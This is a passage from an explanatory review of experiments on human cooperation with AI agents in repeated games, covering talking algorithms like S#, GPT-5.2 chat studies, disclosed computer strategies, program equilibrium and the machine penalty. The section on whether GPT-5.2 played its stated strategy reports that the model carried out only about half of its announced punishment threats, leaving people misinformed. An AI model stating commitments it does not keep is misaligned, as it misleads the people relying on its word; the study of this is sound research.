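- Carnegie is friendly, in the spirit of Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and apologises after punishing.
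- Spock announces plans and punishments without emotion.
- Biff makes the same proposals but adds insults and threats such as "follow me or suffer".
- Thumper listens to the partner's proposals but never speaks.

Oudah and colleagues measured how often people cooperated with the agent, how many points it earned, and its reputation, for which they used two scores. The character score averaged eight ratings, including how likeable, trustworthy and vengeful the agent seemed. The attraction score was based on whether people wanted to play with the agent again and whether it was their favourite partner.

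The friendly, neutral and rude versions of the agent all won more cooperation and more points than the silent one (p < 0.001). These three versions proposed plans in the same words and differed mainly in tone, which had little effect on cooperation. The friendly and neutral versions had almost the same results on every measure. The rude version got a worse character score than the other two.

Talking also changed how people judged S#, a strategy that punishes. When neither algorithm spoke, people gave S# a lower character score than EEE# (p = 0.003) and rated it less trustworthy, less cooperative and less likeable. When the agents used friendly or neutral talk, Oudah and colleagues found no significant difference in reputation between the two, even though people earned less with S#. This resembles Tulli and colleagues' experiment, where people seemed to trust individualistic agents more once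 they knew the rule behind the selfish moves. Perhaps people mind punishment less when the agent tells them what it is for. However, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two algorithms had equally good reputations.

The second study tested the role of plans more directly, with 48 people at Brigham Young University. Oudah and colleagues compared the friendly version of S# with three reduced versions, one friendly, one rude and one silent. The reduced versions could not propose plans, understand the partner's proposals, accept or reject them, or warn of a coming punishment. The reduced friendly version could still greet people, thank them, apologise and make general appeals such as "let's cooperate so we don't hurt each other".

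The full version won more cooperation, earned more points and got a better character score than all three reduced versions (p ≤ 0.001 for each comparison). People also felt that they understood its intentions better. The reduced friendly version did no better than the silent one on any of the four main measures, so being pleasant helped very little without a plan. Oudah and colleagues report in the main text that the full version was best on all four measures, but the supplement shows that its advantage in attraction was significant only against the rude version.

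The second study removed both the ability to state plans and the ability to understand proposals, so it cannot show how much each contributed. An agent that understands a proposal to cooperate can start cooperating sooner without disclosing anything about its own strategy.

Two other results suggest that speaking matters too. In the first study, the silent version could understand proposals as well as the neutral one, yet it won less cooperation. The neutral version's messages were almost all plans, replies to proposals, and comments on defection and punishment. In a game about sharing a set of blocks, Crandall and colleagues also tested an early version of S# that could talk but not respond to its partner's messages. Talking still raised its payoffs with people substantially. In both cases the agent mixed plans with threats and other remarks, so neither result isolates the effect of stating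 a strategy, but listening is unlikely to explain all of the benefit.

### Chatting with a language model

S# can only choose from phrases that its designers wrote, while a language model can discuss a game in ordinary conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either the language model GPT-5.2 or another participant. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. Everyone played seven games, and after each round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Participants learned from the instructions whether their partner was an AI chatbot or a person.

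One group played the AI without chatting, a second chatted with it once before each game, a third chatted with it before every round, and a fourth chatted with a human partner before every round. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, then the estimated percentage of people using each strategy.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per game | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
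|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices | 49 | 84 | 85 | 76 |
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Other strategies | 5 | 20 | 42 | 12 |

A single chat accounted for nearly all of the increase in cooperation with the AI. But in an earlier experiment with pairs of people (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), cooperation was about 11 percentage points higher with a chat every round than with a single chat. People can use later chats to repair cooperation after a defection, but there was less to repair with GPT-5.2, which almost always started by cooperating and rarely defected first.

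When they could chat every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human partner. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. So there was no sign of the machine penalty, the tendency to cooperate less with a machine than with a person who plays the same way. However, people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and only 40 with each other.

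The strategy estimates suggest that people reciprocated with human partners but cooperated unconditionally with the AI. These estimates are less certain than they look, because the cooperative strategies can be told apart only after a defection, and only about 16 per cent of rounds in the two groups that chatted with the AI followed a defection. The difference in tit-for-tat was significant (p = 0.001), but the difference in unconditional cooperation was not (p = 0.062).

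Anwar and Georgalos also ran the experiment at two universities. The groups that chatted with the AI played at Lancaster, and those that did not chat or had a human partner played at Birmingham, so people were not randomly assigned to chat or no chat across the whole sample. Differences between the two groups of students probably can't explain a gap of 35 percentage points, but they could explain a gap of 8.

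### What the chat could have changed

Even when people could not chat with it, GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in the first round, and its later moves usually fitted tit-for-tat. But these people had no way to know this in advance. Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of their games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those. Without chat, both players cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games and 52 per cent in the last three, compared with around 80 per cent from the start with chat.

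One explanation is that people learned from the chat about a strategy they otherwise had to discover through play. In their conclusion, Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people respond well to a partner that announces a simple rule and keeps to it. They add that an agent's openness about its strategy may matter more than its conversational skill.

The experiment did not test that suggestion, because Anwar and Georgalos did not vary whether GPT-5.2 stated a rule. Before a game, the model set out an identifiable rule in 98 per cent of its chats, but it also made a commitment in 98 per cent and discussed payoffs in 78 per cent. People also made promises, and may have felt bound by them. Talk can produce a lot of cooperation without strategy disclosure, since pairs of people cooperated 76 per cent of the time even though only 3 per cent of their chat contributions contained a rule and none contained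 a conditional one.

A direct test would give everyone an AI partner that can send messages and vary only what it may reveal. In one group, it could promise to cooperate but not mention how it would respond to a defection. In another, it would have to state its whole rule. If cooperation were equally high in both groups, stating the rule would have had no effect beyond that of the promise.

### Why promises are easier to believe than threats

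In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate carries little information. Any speaker gains if the listener cooperates, so a player who plans to defect would make the same promise as one who plans to cooperate.

Repeating a game makes some statements more believable. Suppose an agent in the game used by Anwar and Georgalos states that it plays grim trigger. With an 80 per cent chance of continuing, a game lasts five rounds on average. A person who believes this statement can expect 150 points (5 × 30) from steady cooperation. Defecting from the start brings an average of 105 points, with 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four. More generally, cooperating against grim trigger earns at least as many points as defecting if the chance of another round is at least (37 − 30) / (37 − 17), or 35 per cent.

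If both players follow grim trigger, neither gains by defecting first, so a joint promise to play this way can hold without anyone enforcing it. But mutual defection can also sustain itself. Each player's choice depends on which pattern they expect the other to follow, and a message can shape that expectation.

A threat is harder to believe, especially if the players can keep talking. After a defection, both would usually earn more by returning to cooperation immediately than by going through a long punishment, so an agent that can negotiate has a reason not to carry out its threat. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 stated a rule of permanent punishment in 17 per cent of its chats when it could talk only before the game, and in 2 per cent when it could talk before every round.

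The same promise can also deserve more or less trust depending on who makes it. In *Teams promise but do not deliver* (2019), individuals and two-person teams could make promises before playing a trust game. Promises raised cooperation among individuals. Teams promised to cooperate just as often but consistently broke their word.

### Did GPT-5.2 play the strategy it stated?

Anwar and Georgalos checked whether players' statements matched their next moves. In the group that chatted with the AI every round, they could check GPT-5.2 and the people it played with separately. The table shows how many statements of each common type matched the speaker's next move.

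| Stated rule | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 390 of 436 (89%) | 7 of 7 |
| Conditional rule, details unclear | 196 of 198 (99%) | 9 of 12 |
| Grim trigger | 12 of 14 | 1 of 1 |
| Always cooperate | 5 of 5 | 5 of 6 |

GPT-5.2 usually made the move its stated rule prescribed, but this is a fairly easy test. If both players have cooperated so far, an agent that claims to play tit-for-tat only has to cooperate again, as an unconditional cooperator would. A harder test is whether the agent punishes a defection after saying it would.

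Players were much less reliable about carrying out threats. In 108 cases, a player threatened to punish a partner who had defected in the previous round, but the player then defected in only half of them. In their abstract, Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the human participants, but their breakdown by speaker shows that people made only about 14 of the 558 threats in this group, and GPT-5.2 made the rest. Even if all 14 were among the 108 cases, GPT-5.2 must have carried out between 43 and 57 per cent of its own threats in those cases. Most of the 46 tit-for-tat statements that did not fit the model's next move were probably threats of this kind that it did not carry out.

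Some of these threats may not have been broken. After a defection, an agent might offer to cooperate now and punish only if the other player defected again. If it then cooperated, the check would count the threat as unfulfilled, although the agent had done what it said. Anwar and Georgalos classified the messages with a program that matched patterns of words, which would not reliably distinguish a threat about this round from one about the next. In a sample too small to settle the question, speakers carried out 14 of 23 threats identified by human coders and 9 of 19 identified by the program.

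When people could chat every round, those who believed GPT-5.2's threats would therefore have expected more punishment than they got. This may have done them little harm, since it would have encouraged them to cooperate. But they would have been misinformed about the consequences when deciding whether to defect.

The experiment contains much less evidence about whether people kept their word to the AI. They stated only 26 rules that Anwar and Georgalos could check, and followed 22 of them. The 94 to 98 per cent rate of kept promises that Anwar and Georgalos report again comes mostly from GPT-5.2. When people talked with each other, they cooperated in 85 per cent of decisions that followed a promise and 78 per cent of those that did not, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.27). A partner could learn little from these promises about what the person would do next, which fits the broken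 commitments that Crandall and colleagues observed.

### Robots that criticise what they do themselves

An agent can also create expectations about its play by criticising other players. If a robot condemns someone for being selfish, people may assume it is cooperative. In *Walk the Talk!*, Correia and colleagues studied what happens when the robot's own play contradicts its criticism. Each participant played For The Record with one robot that always contributed to the band and one that always served its own interest. For some participants the generous robot criticised selfish choices, and for others the selfish robot did.

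People apparently judged a robot's criticism by comparing it with how the robot played. Criticism did not damage their view of a robot that met its own standard. When the selfish robot criticised, people seemed to become more uncomfortable with it because its words did not match its play, although Correia and colleagues state this finding cautiously.

In this design, only selfish robots said one thing and did another, so the discomfort may be specific to selfish robots that lecture people. A generous robot that announced a selfish plan and then contributed would also break its word, but its teammates would benefit. Comparing reactions to the two robots would show whether people care about consistency itself or mainly about being let down.

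## What people do when they know the exact rule an agent follows

People who hear an agent announce its plan still have to decide whether to believe it. That doubt disappears if an experimenter explains the program that chooses the agent's moves and the program can't depart from its rule. The person's best choice is then whatever earns them the most against that rule. Whether this reduces the agent's earnings, and by how much, depends on the game.

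### What disclosure costs in matching pennies

In matching pennies, a person and an agent each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Suppose the person wins 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the agent's score is the reverse. If the agent plays heads with probability p, the person earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points by playing heads and 1 − 2p by playing tails.

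| What the agent discloses | Best reply | Person's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| "I play heads 50 per cent of the time, at random" | Anything | 0 |
| "I play heads 60 per cent of the time, at random" | Always heads | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| "My next move is heads" | Heads | 1 |

Every reply to the 50/50 mixture does equally well, so the agent loses nothing by disclosing it. An agent that discloses the 60/40 mixture loses 0.2 points a round, or 20 points over a hundred rounds. An agent that discloses its next move loses a full point, even if it chose that move by tossing a fair coin. The 50/50 agent's moves also have to be random. An agent that strictly alternates between heads and tails plays heads half the time, but a person who knows the rule and has seen one move can win every round after it.

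The 50/50 mixture is the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average score against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy. Disclosure hurts an agent only if its strategy lacks that guarantee. Strategies for complicated games usually have weaknesses, which disclosure makes easier to find.

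Experiments have not measured how much easier it is to exploit an agent when people know its exact rule. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments with computer players, ten of them on equilibrium play in competitive games of this kind. People learned to exploit computers that did not play the equilibrium strategy, and even some fairly sophisticated learning algorithms. But they usually had a hundred rounds or more to learn this, and March does not class any of the ten experiments as having disclosed the full rule.

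### A robot that plays grim trigger

The evidence is better for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, play against a computer that followed grim trigger. The instructions explained the rule without naming it, and called the two moves X and Y rather than cooperation and defection.

Before they could start, participants had to pass a quiz that included a question about what the computer would do after they had defected. Before making their own move, they also saw a reminder on the decision screen of the computer's move in the coming round. They earned one cent per point in six of their 24 games.

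Each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 120 and the other got 15. After each round, the game continued with probability d, which stayed the same throughout a game and appeared on the screen. A person who always cooperates can expect this many points:

75 + 75d + 75d² + … = 75/(1 − d)

A person who always defects gets 120 points in the first round and 30 in every later one:

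120 + 30d + 30d² + … = 120 + 30d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) shows that cooperating is better when 75 is greater than 120 − 90d, or when d is greater than 0.5. This is because defecting gains 45 points at once (120 − 75) but loses 45 in each later round (75 − 30). When d is 0.5, a game has on average one round after the first, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

Duffy and colleagues used six values of d, four times each. The formulas give the following expected points.

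| Chance of another round (d) | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 83 | 123 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 130 |
| 0.33 | 112 | 135 |
| 0.40 | 125 | 140 |
| 0.67 | 227 | 181 |
| 0.70 | 250 | 190 |

The best reply is to defect throughout 16 of the games and cooperate throughout the other eight. Switching partway through a game never helps on average. The chance of another round stays the same, so if cooperating is best in round 1, it is still best in round 4. Once a person has defected, the computer never cooperates again, whatever the person does, so cooperating earns 15 points and defecting earns 30.

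This is why Duffy and colleagues chose grim trigger over tit-for-tat. Mistakes would have been much harder to identify against tit-for-tat. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to it only if d is above 0.75, and a person who has defected may have good reason to cooperate again.

### How well people used the rule

In the first round, 9.5 per cent of participants' choices were cooperative when the chance of another round, d, was 0.1, and 76 per cent when it was 0.7. For comparison, Duffy and colleagues calculated how often pairs of people would cooperate at the same values of d, using Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates from experiments between people.

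| First-round cooperation (%) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to grim trigger | 0 | 100 |
| People facing the computer | 9.5 | 76 |
| Human pairs without experience (estimate) | 45.5 | 56 |
| Human pairs after 25 games (estimate) | 16 | 63 |

People who knew the computer's rule responded to the length of the game much more strongly than inexperienced human pairs would, and somewhat more strongly than experienced ones. But their cooperation rose gradually, while the best reply switches from never cooperating to always cooperating at d = 0.5. Over all rounds, and after adjusting for earlier defections, people cooperated about 47 percentage points more often at d = 0.4 than at d = 0.1, although defecting is best at both. Between 0.4 and 0.7, where the whole change should have happened, the increase was only about 22 points. Participants seem to have understood that longer games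 favour cooperation, but not how long a game must be for cooperation to be the best reply.

Overall, 65 per cent of participants' choices matched the best reply. Someone who cooperated every time without reading the rule would have matched it in 54 per cent of choices. Always cooperating or always defecting would have earned 3,600 points over all 24 games, and the best reply would have earned 4,050. Participants averaged 3,835, about half of the possible gain over 3,600, and 16 of them finished below 3,600. Only two of the 100 played the best reply throughout.

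The clearest mistake was to cooperate after defecting in the same game, which 52 per cent of participants did at least once. Some may have pressed the wrong button or wanted to check that the computer really would defect. Those explanations are less convincing for the 24 per cent who did it in three or more games, particularly since the screen had just shown them what the computer would do next.

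Other departures from the best reply were more deliberate. Some people cooperated at first and then defected, apparently trying to time this for the last round. Duffy and colleagues call this "sniping", after the practice of bidding in the last seconds of an auction. A person who knew when each game would end could have earned 4,680 points this way. Nobody could know, because the chance of another round was the same after every round, but a lucky guess earned many points. Of the 19 people who earned at least 4,050 points, 17 had not followed the best reply.

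Participants also answered seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a common measure of how readily people stop to reflect. People who solved more puzzles tended to earn more in the games, about 26 points per extra correct answer, and cooperated after defecting less often. Those with high puzzle scores responded more strongly to the chance of another round, but they also became less cooperative as a game went on, which is consistent with sniping. Among people with low puzzle scores, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more. Patience should make no difference in a game that lasts a few rounds and pays out within the hour, so these people may have fallen back on their usual habits when the calculation was too hard.

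People can therefore be told a rule and still fail to use it well. The participants knew what the computer would do next, and a test that asked them to predict its moves would have shown few errors in their mental model. They went wrong in working out what the computer's future replies meant for their own choice. An experimenter could tell them that cooperation is the better choice when the chance of another round is above one half. That might help them play much better, but it would be advice about how to play as well as disclosure of the agent's strategy.

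Duffy and colleagues measured how far people fell short of the best reply, but not how much the disclosure helped them, because no group faced the same computer without knowing its rule.

### The wider pattern in experiments with computer players

March surveys experiments and finds that people generally play more selfishly and rationally with computers than with other people, and often learn to exploit the computers. In public goods games, people contribute around half as much when the other group members are computers. However, sophisticated trading programs have outperformed people in experimental markets, and in a game about competing firms, people beat many simple learning algorithms but could not beat one that worked by imitation.

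In 50 of the 90 experiments March classified, participants in at least one condition were told the program's full rule. In others, they were given only a general description, such as that the computer would try to earn as much as possible for itself, or were told only that a computer was playing.

Researchers gave people full information about the computer's rule in 37 of the 46 conditions where it followed an equilibrium strategy, but rarely when it used an algorithm that adapted to the person's play. Much of the evidence that people exploit computers therefore comes from people who found the computer's weakness by playing, so we can't learn much from it about the effects of disclosure.

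The effect of disclosing a rule also depends on the game. March describes an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma knew they had a 50 per cent chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat. They cooperated more than people in sessions without computers. Even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate for a while if the partner might return it. In several auction experiments, by contrast, people bid in much the same way against computers whose rule they knew as against other people. Their mistakes apparently had little to do with uncertainty about the other bidders.

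Besides helping people predict an agent, disclosing its rule may lead them to copy it. March warns that people may take the computer's strategy for a recommendation. A person who copied grim trigger against the Irvine computer would have cooperated in every round of every game. Copying could therefore explain some of the excess cooperation in the short games, though the experiment could not detect it.

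### Forecasting prices among computer traders

An experiment on asset markets shows how hard it can be to identify the effect of disclosure. *It is Not Just Confusion!* (Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa, 2017) examines why prices in experimental markets differ so much from the asset's value. Traders may misunderstand the asset, or they may understand it but expect others to pay the wrong price.

The asset paid 12 units of money at the end of each of ten periods and then became worthless. It was worth 120 at the start, 108 after the first payment, and so on, and everyone had a table of these values. Some participants traded in groups of six. Others each traded with five computers and learned the computers' exact rule, which was to offer to buy and sell at the value of the remaining payments.

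Before trading began, participants forecast the price in all ten periods. The median error was 58 per cent of the asset's average value in the human groups and 32 per cent among people who faced computers. Akiyama and colleagues compared these forecasts, not market prices, though March reports the result as a drop of half in mispricing. Comparing market prices would have been pointless, because five computers trading at the correct value would hold the price close to it whatever the person did.

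People who knew the computers' rule could have avoided all error by copying the right answers from their table, but more than half of the median error remained. The benefit was concentrated among people who did well on three puzzles like those in the Irvine experiment. For those who got all three right, the median error was 57 per cent in the human groups and 18 per cent with computers. Akiyama and colleagues found no significant difference for people with lower scores.

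Akiyama and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing uncertainty about other traders. But only one group read in its instructions that five of the six traders would treat the table's values as the right price, and this may have helped that group understand the asset itself. Earlier experiments had reduced mispricing just by explaining the falling value more clearly, for instance by describing the asset as stock in a gold mine that was running out.

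### Separating the rule from the machine

The asset-market experiment replaced people with machines and also disclosed the machines' rule. Studies often make both changes together, because a researcher can state a program's rule exactly but not a human player's. The replacement can affect behaviour by itself. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found in nine experiments that people were less inclined to cooperate with AI agents than with other people. So if people cooperate less after learning a computer's rule, the rule may not be the cause.

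The same problem affects the comparison between the Irvine participants and human pairs. People may have defected more in the short games because they did not care about a computer's score. But that would have lowered cooperation in the long games too, and in those games people cooperated more with the computer than the estimates predict for human pairs. It is more likely that people played differently because they were certain how the computer would respond, although a comparison across different experiments can't confirm this.

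A cleaner test gives everyone the same kind of opponent and varies only what they know about it. Pool and Grofman came close to this in an older experiment with 41 young people in West Germany, reported in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. Each person played three 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a computer. Mutual cooperation paid each player 5 pfennigs, and mutual defection paid nothing. If only one player defected, the defector won 8 pfennigs and the cooperator lost 3.

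The computer copied the person's previous move with a probability of 5/8 in some games and 7/8 in others. Against the 5/8 version, steady cooperation earned an average of 2 pfennigs a round (5 × 5/8 − 3 × 3/8) and steady defection earned 3 (8 × 3/8). Against the 7/8 version, cooperation earned 4 and defection 1.

Some participants also received a hint, supposedly from a spy in the computer room, that the computer kept to one strategy for the whole game and that this strategy might depend on the participant's earlier moves. The table shows how often people cooperated.

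| Computer's rule | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with probability 5/8 (defecting pays) | 25% | 37% |
| Copies with probability 7/8 (cooperating pays) | 43% | 55% |

The hint told people that their moves might influence the computer but not how strongly, and the best reply depended on the strength. When given the hint, people cooperated more with both versions of the computer, which would have helped them against one and cost them money against the other. However, the experiment was small, and a test of how the hint affected changes in cooperation between the first two games gave only p < 0.10. If the effect is real, a true but incomplete disclosure can lead people away from the best reply.

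### Games in which every player can read every strategy

In these experiments, only the agent disclosed its strategy. A computer that disclosed grim trigger could win cooperation because its moves depended on the person's earlier moves. An unconditional cooperator lacks this protection against exploitation, although in the experiment by Tulli and colleagues, people did not visibly exploit the ones that stated their strategy. If both players' strategies are disclosed, a strategy can also depend on the other player's strategy, which makes cooperation possible even in a single round.

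Computer scientists and game theorists study this idea as program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it moves. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player gets 3 points, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This arrangement is fragile because the program defects even against one that behaves the same way but has one line written differently. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too. They also designed programs that simulate the other program but sometimes cooperate without simulating it, so that two of them don't simulate each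 other forever. Reading arbitrary code has proved much harder in practice. In a 2013 tournament, the top three programs played at random without using their opponents' code.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced the programs with short documents in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units of money equally with the other player, the recipient, or takes them all. The dictator's document gives the rule for deciding, which can depend on what the recipient's document says. The dictator's document alone determines the decision, so it is binding, unlike the announcements that agents make about their own play.

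A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both documents and made every decision. The results show which written rules do well when a language model applies them. They are not evidence of how people respond to a disclosed strategy, because no person read the strategies during play.

Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself. Each extra unit of money adds fewer points than the last, so half the money is worth 3.43 points and all of it is worth 4.11. A dictator therefore loses 0.68 points by sharing half, and the recipient gains about five times as much.

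| Strategy | When it shares | Times it shared (of 9) | Times others or its copy shared with it (of 9) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperators that are not "overly generous" | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | With strategies that return cooperation | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
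| Anti-exploiter | With strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would cooperate with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | With strategies that take the other player into account | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

All seven conditional strategies beat both unconditional ones. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous did badly because Selfish, Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator and Intelligence took everything from it. Cooperation coalition did this to punish strategies that keep giving to selfish players.

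Other language models interpreted the documents in nearly the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 of 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. But Mirror's success depended partly on the model reading the documents. When two copies of Mirror meet, each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with their documents, and the model chose sharing.

The ranking also depends heavily on the scoring. If players were scored on money alone, sharing would cost a dictator 30 units and give the recipient 30, creating no extra value. With the same 81 decisions, Cooperation coalition would then rank first and Selfish third, with Mirror tied for fourth. Conditional cooperation does best here partly because, under Glass's scoring, a dictator who shares loses less than the recipient gains.

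Glass also simulated populations in which strategies become more common when they score well. With strong selection, about 80 per cent of 2,000 random starting populations ended up split evenly between Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, with Generous almost extinct. In the rest, Chivalry was common enough at the start to make taking from generous players a losing strategy, and Generous survived at about a sixth of the population.

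## Disclosing that a player is a machine, or how strong it is

People who meet an artificial agent usually don't learn its strategy. They may learn only that it is a computer program, or that it plays better than any human, so they have to guess how it plays from what they already believe about machines.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people play three 50-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against the same language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers introduced it once as a person, once as a language model and once as a program following rules written by experts. They described the program as predictable but did not reveal its rules. Most of their measures of cooperation changed with the label. The differences began with what people expected, though the model could adapt to each person's play and so may have widened them.

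### The machine penalty

The machine penalty, people's lower willingness to cooperate with a partner they know is a machine, is hard to measure because machines and people usually play differently. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, solved this by giving about half of their participants false information about whether their partner was a person or a machine. They recruited 698 people on Mechanical Turk to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, either with another person or with S++, the algorithm that S# is based on. The table shows how many people were in each group.

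| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was a person | 170 | 180 |
| Partner was S++ | 160 | 188 |

Regardless of what they had been told about their partner, people cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with S++ and 41 per cent with other people. Cooperation between people declined during the game, while S++ kept it steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which more than cancelled the algorithm's advantage. As a result, people cooperated less with S++ when it was labelled as a bot than with people labelled as human. This gap closed towards the end only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

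The label had no significant effect in round 1. In round 2, people who thought their partner was human had about 60 per cent higher odds of cooperating, after adjusting for the partner's first move. In round 3, their odds were about 50 per cent higher. The round 1 estimate is too imprecise to show that people began without a bias, since it is compatible with an effect as large as round 3's.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people did not overcome their prejudice even after experiencing the algorithm's cooperation. Talal Rahwan, a senior author, put it more strongly in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*: "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice."

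The data don't fully support that claim, because the label also affected the algorithm. S++ starts with an expectation of 3 points a round, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and lowers it when its partner defects. The lower the expectation, the less likely S++ is to attempt mutual cooperation. The expectation fell further when people knew S++ was a bot, so in later rounds some people may have been responding sensibly to a partner that had become less cooperative. The experiment shows the total effect of the label over 50 rounds, but cannot show how much of it was due to stubborn prejudice.

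Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that they were playing a bot and that, according to the data, they would do better by treating it like a person. This made essentially no difference. The researchers did not tell them that S++ rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection, so people still had no way to work out why cooperating would benefit them.

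### When a label improves people's choices

Labels had a more useful effect when people could choose their partners. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues used a game in which a selector receives 10 points and can ask each of two candidates a question. The selector then either keeps the points or gives them to one candidate. If given, the points triple to 30, and the chosen candidate returns some of them. Afterwards, the selector sees how much each candidate had decided to return if chosen.

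Half the candidates were people and half were agents running on the language model GPT-4o. In the first study, the agents returned 19 points on average and the people about 11, so a selector who knew this would nearly always have chosen an agent. But the selectors did not know that any candidates were artificial, and they chose people and agents about equally often. They underestimated the agents' returns by 5.4 points and, by the last round, overestimated the people's by about 4 points, so they seem to have credited people with the agents' generosity.

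In the second study, all 300 participants knew that some candidates might be bots, but only half saw labels showing which ones. Selectors who saw labels preferred people at first, choosing them 59 per cent of the time in the first two rounds when they invested. In the last five rounds, they chose people only 42 per cent of the time. On average, they earned 2.7 points a round less than the best available choice would have earned them, compared with 3.9 points less for selectors without labels (p = 0.025). They still underestimated the agents in the final round, but only by 1.8 points. The evidence for both the early preference for people and the later preference for agents was fairly weak (p = 0.038 for each, based on 15 groups).

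The labels let selectors learn how generous the agents were by combining what they saw from different agents, though the labels themselves did not show this. A selector who had just seen one agent return 19 points could expect something similar from the next. This worked because the agents all ran on the same model and behaved alike. A label would be less useful if some machines were generous and others selfish.

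There are two other reasons why the label did less harm here than in the prisoner's dilemma. The GPT-4o agents could not learn from earlier rounds, so they stayed generous even when selectors avoided them, whereas S++ became less cooperative. Selectors could also benefit from an agent's generosity only by choosing it, while in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the partner to cooperate can earn more in that round by defecting.

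### Distrust or exploitation

Some people appear more willing to exploit a machine than a person. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) recorded both what people did and what they expected their partner to do. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperated as readily with an artificial agent as with a person. In repeated games with a fixed end, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect while expecting their partner to cooperate, even though the agent was playing on behalf of a human.

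The nine experiments by Karpus and colleagues support the same conclusion. According to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, participants expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as people but were less willing to cooperate in return. The machine penalty in these games seems to come at least partly from a weaker sense of obligation, not just from distrust.

People may also feel less obligation to a machine when nobody benefits from its winnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, which combines a review of more than 160 studies with an online experiment on 1,198 people, reports that studies differ widely in what happens to the machine's earnings and in what participants know about this. It also reports that people treated machines differently depending on who received the money. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies,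 but not the whole penalty, since Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a penalty even when a person received the machine's earnings.

### A group experiment in which the label made little difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no sign of a machine penalty in a public goods game. Their 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one computer player. Some groups were told that the computer player was human, and others that it was an AI. In each round, every player had 100 tokens to keep or contribute. The computer contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the previous round's average, and participants were not told which strategy it used.

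People contributed 0.4 fewer tokens when the fourth player was labelled as an AI, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens, a limit they had not set before the study. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because their model does not account for the three participants in each group influencing one another.

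Participants saw only the group's total contribution after each round, so they could not tell what the fourth player had done. Average contributions were similar whether that player gave 100 tokens every time or none. If people hardly reacted to so large a difference, a label was unlikely to affect them. The result is good evidence about groups where individual contributions are hidden, but weak evidence against a penalty when people can see what a particular machine does.

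Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that a human majority helped. They cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which participants cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. This gap closed only when players could both reward and punish one another.

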